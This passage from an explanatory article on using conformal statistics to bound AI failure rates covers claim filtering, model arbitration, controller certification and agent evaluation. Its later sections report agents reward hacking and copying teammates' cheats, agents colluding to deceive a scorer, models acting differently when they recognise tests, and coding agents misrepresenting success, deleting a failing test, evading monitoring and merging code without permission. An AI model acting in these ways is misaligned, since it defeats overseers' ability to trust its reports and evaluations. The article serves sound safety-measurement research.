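| Conformal Policy Control | One input and one action | 1 if the action breaks a rule, otherwise 0 | A trusted model that already meets the target, known action probabilities, a stable mix of inputs |
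| DEPLOY-RL | A whole trained controller | 1 if the method approves an unsafe controller, otherwise 0 | Exchangeable controllers, realistic test conditions |

### Filtering false claims

An answer to a medical question may contain ten or twenty claims. Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024 to give each claim a confidence score and delete those that score too low. Their loss is 1 if any remaining claim is false. A team with 99 calibration answers and a 10% target finds the highest-scoring false claim in each answer, sorts these scores and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold. By the rank argument, a new answer has at most a 10% chance of keeping a false claim.

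Under this loss, an answer with one false claim among twenty counts as a total failure. Prinster and colleagues limit the share of remaining claims that are false. This is a weaker promise, because a 10% limit would allow one false claim in every ten-claim answer. Deleting more claims can also increase their loss. If one of five claims is false, the share is 20%, and deleting a true claim raises it to 25%.

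Their rule starts at the most cautious threshold and relaxes it step by step, stopping before the average calibration loss, with B added for the next case, exceeds α. They prove that the expected loss is then at most α + Kε, where K is the fastest rate at which a loss can change with the threshold, and ε limits how far the chosen threshold moves, on average, when one calibration case replaces another. But an answer's share of false claims jumps whenever the filter deletes a claim, so no finite K exists unless the team smooths the loss. The evidence for using the rule to filter claims is therefore mainly experimental.

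Prinster and colleagues tested the rule on medical answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. GPT-4o divided the answers into claims, and the labels came from comparing each claim with a reference answer. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below every target. The rule kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, and often many more, though Learn then Test gives a stronger guarantee about individual calibration sets. Neither method detects omissions, so an answer can have a loss of zero even if it leaves out a vital warning.

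### Choosing between two models

Conformal Arbitrage needs only the scores that two models give to a fixed list of possible answers.

1. The first model scores every answer, for example for helpfulness.
2. The method keeps each answer whose score is within λ of the highest.
3. If only one answer remains, the user receives it.
4. Otherwise a more cautious model, or a person, chooses among the remaining answers.

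A higher λ gives the cautious model more answers to choose from, so the loss cannot increase with λ and ordinary conformal risk control applies.

Overman and Bayati first used the method to save money on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, answered first and GPT-4.1 was the backup. They calibrated on 400 questions, tested on 284 and repeated this 30 times. The limit is on how much accuracy the user may lose compared with always using the large model:

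| Permitted loss of accuracy | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Questions sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 55.9% | $0.03 | 0% |
| 25 points | 62.1% | $0.19 | 28% |
| 10 points | 76.6% | $0.41 | 62% |
| 5 points | 80.6% | $0.52 | 79% |
| Large model only | 83.3% | $0.62 | 100% |

The limits held by a wide margin, probably because the loss gives no credit for questions that only the small model gets right. The gain over choosing a model at random at the same cost was modest, at most 3.1 points, and random choice did slightly better under the loosest limit.

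The second test used 3,552 prompts, each with two replies, where the more helpful reply was not the safer one. Annotators graded the harm in each reply from 0 to 3. Used alone, the helpful model chose replies that were on average 0.68 grades more harmful than the safer one. With a limit of 0.30, that average fell to 0.25, but the share of prompts that received the more helpful reply also fell, from 52% to 33%. Overman and Bayati's formula assumes a maximum loss of 1, although the loss here can reach 3. With 500 calibration prompts, the correction is only 0.004.

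This test used the annotators' own grades in place of the cautious model's scores, so it missed no harmful replies. A real cautious model would miss some, and the guarantee covers only harm that its scores reflect. Overman and Bayati also note that they studied only single-step multiple-choice tasks.

### Staying close to a trusted model

Prinster and colleagues' main method applies when a developer has an old model with an acceptable record and a new one that may be better or worse. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each input. The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the old policy's, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (In this method, β is a cap and not a confidence level.)

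Suppose there are two possible actions, A and B. The old model chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the new one chooses A 20% and B 80%. If A does harm in 5% of cases and B in 30%, the old model's risk is 7.5% and the new one's is 25%. With β = 0.5, the cap leaves A at 0.2 and cuts B to 0.05. After rescaling, the combined policy chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%, and its risk is 10%.

In practice the developer doesn't know the 5% and the 30%, so it estimates the risk at each β from the old model's logged actions, reweighting them much as a hospital reweights scans for a new mix of patients. It starts with a very low β and raises it, stopping before the weighted average loss, including an allowance for the next case, exceeds α. The shift between models is easier to correct for than a change in patients because the developer can calculate how often each model would take each action.

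The expected loss is at most α + max(α, B − α)ε, where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. If α is 10%, B is 1 and ε is 0.05, the expected loss is at most 14.5%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

In three tests on tabular data, the method kept violations of an artificial rule to the 20% target while a model chose its own training examples. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols that had to obey fixed rules, as a stand-in for designing proteins. Without a limit on violations, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. Limits above 60% slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer proposals. This gain in efficiency is useful, but it is little evidence of how limits as strict as the hospital's 10% would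 perform.

### Certifying a whole controller

Jang and colleagues call a controller unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios drawn from an agreed description of operating conditions. They train a neural network to predict from a small number of simulations whether a controller is unsafe. They calibrate the network on about 500 other controllers and add the 451st smallest prediction error to each new prediction as a safety margin. The method approves a controller if this total is at most 5% and rejects it if the prediction alone is above 5%. Otherwise, it abstains and a conventional controller takes over.

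The method cannot approve anything unless the margin alone is at most 5 percentage points. The network must therefore give all but 49 of the unsafe calibration controllers a score of at least 95%.

The theorem guarantees at most a 10% probability that a controller is both unsafe and approved, so if the method approved only 20% of controllers, half of those could be unsafe. But in simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, only 4.4% of approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. When the operating conditions differed from the agreed description by 30%, that 4.4% rose to 19.4%, or to 9.2% with repeated recalibration.

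The 500 controllers came from 18 training configurations, each run with 28 random seeds. An engineer who trains a hundred controllers and submits the best one breaks exchangeability, as a hospital does when it uses its calibration scans to pick a vendor. A language-model developer would have a harder problem, because even a 10% limit needs at least nine comparable earlier models, and models from different years are hardly exchangeable.

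### When actions change later inputs

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a serious error at each step, independently of the other steps. About 40% of its 50-step tasks will then contain a serious error. To lower that share to 10%, the developer would have to reduce the error rate per step to about 0.2%.

In practice, an agent's steps aren't independent. If an agent deletes the wrong file in step 3, it faces a situation in step 4 that a test of single steps may never have included. The natural unit for calibration is therefore the whole task. Tasks can be exchangeable even if the steps inside them are not, but the developer then has far fewer cases, and each one takes more work to label.

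Whole tasks can also affect each other when agents share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

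A developer who tested agents one at a time could measure a rate near 2% and then deploy them where the rate is 44%. A test of one network would be closer to a single case than to 256, because one early cheat can spread to many agents. Catching the cheat may not stop the spread, since Vaid found that most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

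### When users adapt

Users who try to bypass a model's safeguards learn from each attempt. The safety-testing company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to bypass safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded in 2.8% of attempts.

Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average. If every message had the same independent chance of success, nearly everyone who kept trying would have succeeded. Only 1,179 participants succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up early, but successful attackers probably also reused what worked. The 2.8% therefore describes one group of attackers at one time. After someone publishes a working attack, the same model could fail far more often.

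A developer could respond to new attacks with adaptive conformal inference, provided that someone labels each outcome soon afterwards.

### When a model recognises a test

Exchangeability fails if a case contains clues about whether it comes from the test or from deployment, and those clues affect the loss. A scan model has no way to behave better when the hospital is testing it, but a language model can pick up clues, such as an unrealistic company name or a task that seems designed to tempt it, and may act differently.

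Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never fails when it recognises one. If it fails in 2% of all tests, the failures all come from the 20% that it mistakes for real use, so its failure rate in those tests is 10%. We should expect the same rate in deployment if the model recognises deployment as real use and those tests are otherwise typical. Normally, 299 tests without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in deployment, but if the model recognises 80% of tests, the bound is about 5%. If it recognises every test, no number of tests gives a bound.

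The correction depends on the 80%, which is hard to measure. A developer can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but the model may also respond to clues without mentioning them. More tests of the same kind don't help, because they repeat the same clues. Reweighting can't help either if the model can distinguish every test from real use.

A test can also err in the opposite direction by provoking behaviour that real use would not. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Most users' tasks have no such scorer. Because the agents communicated, a statistician also couldn't treat them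 as 1,200 independent cases.

### What 25 scenarios can establish

Developers often test an agent many times on a few scenarios. Repeating a scenario shows how reliably the agent handles it, but adds no information about scenarios the developer didn't include. Suppose an agent always cheats in 10% of deployment scenarios and never cheats in the rest. A random sample of 25 scenarios has about a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) of including none where the agent cheats, whether the developer runs each scenario once or a thousand times.

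If none of 25 scenarios shows a failure, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios with failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. Running each scenario five times and treating the 125 runs as independent cases would give a bound of 2.4%, and 40 runs each would give 0.3%. Both are far too low as bounds on that share.

Gray Swan's tracker has a benchmark of this size. Its cheating score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Some scenarios must have had more than five runs, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, and no whole number of runs out of 125 gives that percentage.

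The best score, 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, means that it cheated in at least one scenario, so the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios in which it sometimes cheats is at least 17.6%. The upper loss variable L⁺ can also bound the average cheating rate if each scenario's share of cheating runs counts as one loss between 0 and 1. That bound is about 12%, or 15 times the score, whether the cheating was concentrated in one scenario or spread over all 25.

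Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. The L⁺ bound would be about 15% even if the cheating were spread evenly over the scenarios. Faisal's narrower interval presumably relies on an approximation or describes only these 25 scenarios. If scenarios in the same environment tend to fail together, the number of independent cases is closer to 11, and the bound would be 23.8% even if the model never cheated in the test.

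All these bounds assume that the scenarios are a random sample from deployment, but Gray Swan's researchers wrote them. The company keeps them private so they stay out of training data, which prevents one kind of bias but doesn't make them representative. The scores may be higher than the rates in ordinary use if the researchers chose situations where agents are especially likely to cheat, or lower if they missed a common situation where agents cheat. The tracker is much better evidence for comparing models, since every model is tested on the same scenarios and the scores range from 0.8% to 62.8%.

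### What logs of real use can add

Logs of real use come closest to a sample from deployment. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 coding-agent sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent failed to convert one of a set of tests, deleted it, and then reported that it had converted the set.

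If the sessions were independent, the 95% upper bound on each rate would be about 2.3%, much tighter than 25 scenarios can give. But one person's sessions probably resemble each other, so the number of independent cases may be closer to the number of users or projects. A company whose staff use agents differently would also need its own logs, or would at least need to reweight these to match its own mix of tasks. The rates also include only failures that the reviewers noticed, and a log is likely to miss successful evasion of monitoring.

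Logs are also less useful for a new agent than for the one that produced them. They record how files, programs and people responded to the old agent's actions, and the new agent may act differently. Prinster and colleagues' reweighting corrects for this difference one action at a time. Over a whole task, the weights for the individual actions multiply, so if the new agent is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 logged actions, the task gets a weight of 117. A few such tasks would dominate the estimate. The developer could instead give the new agent the opening request from each logged task and let it work in a copy of the original environment. Because these requests are real, the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested, but the developer still has to simulate everyone who would have replied to it.

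Knowledge about what an agent is able to do can be more dependable than knowledge about what it usually does. Some agents in Zhang's study merged code into a project's main version without permission. If the system makes that impossible, the rate of this failure is zero for any model, user or mix of tasks. Similarly, a spending limit gives a known bound B on financial loss. Keeping agents from seeing each other's work makes it more reasonable to treat their tasks as independent, if the isolation holds. None of these measures limits harm from actions the agent must be free to take, such as writing code that a person will later trust.
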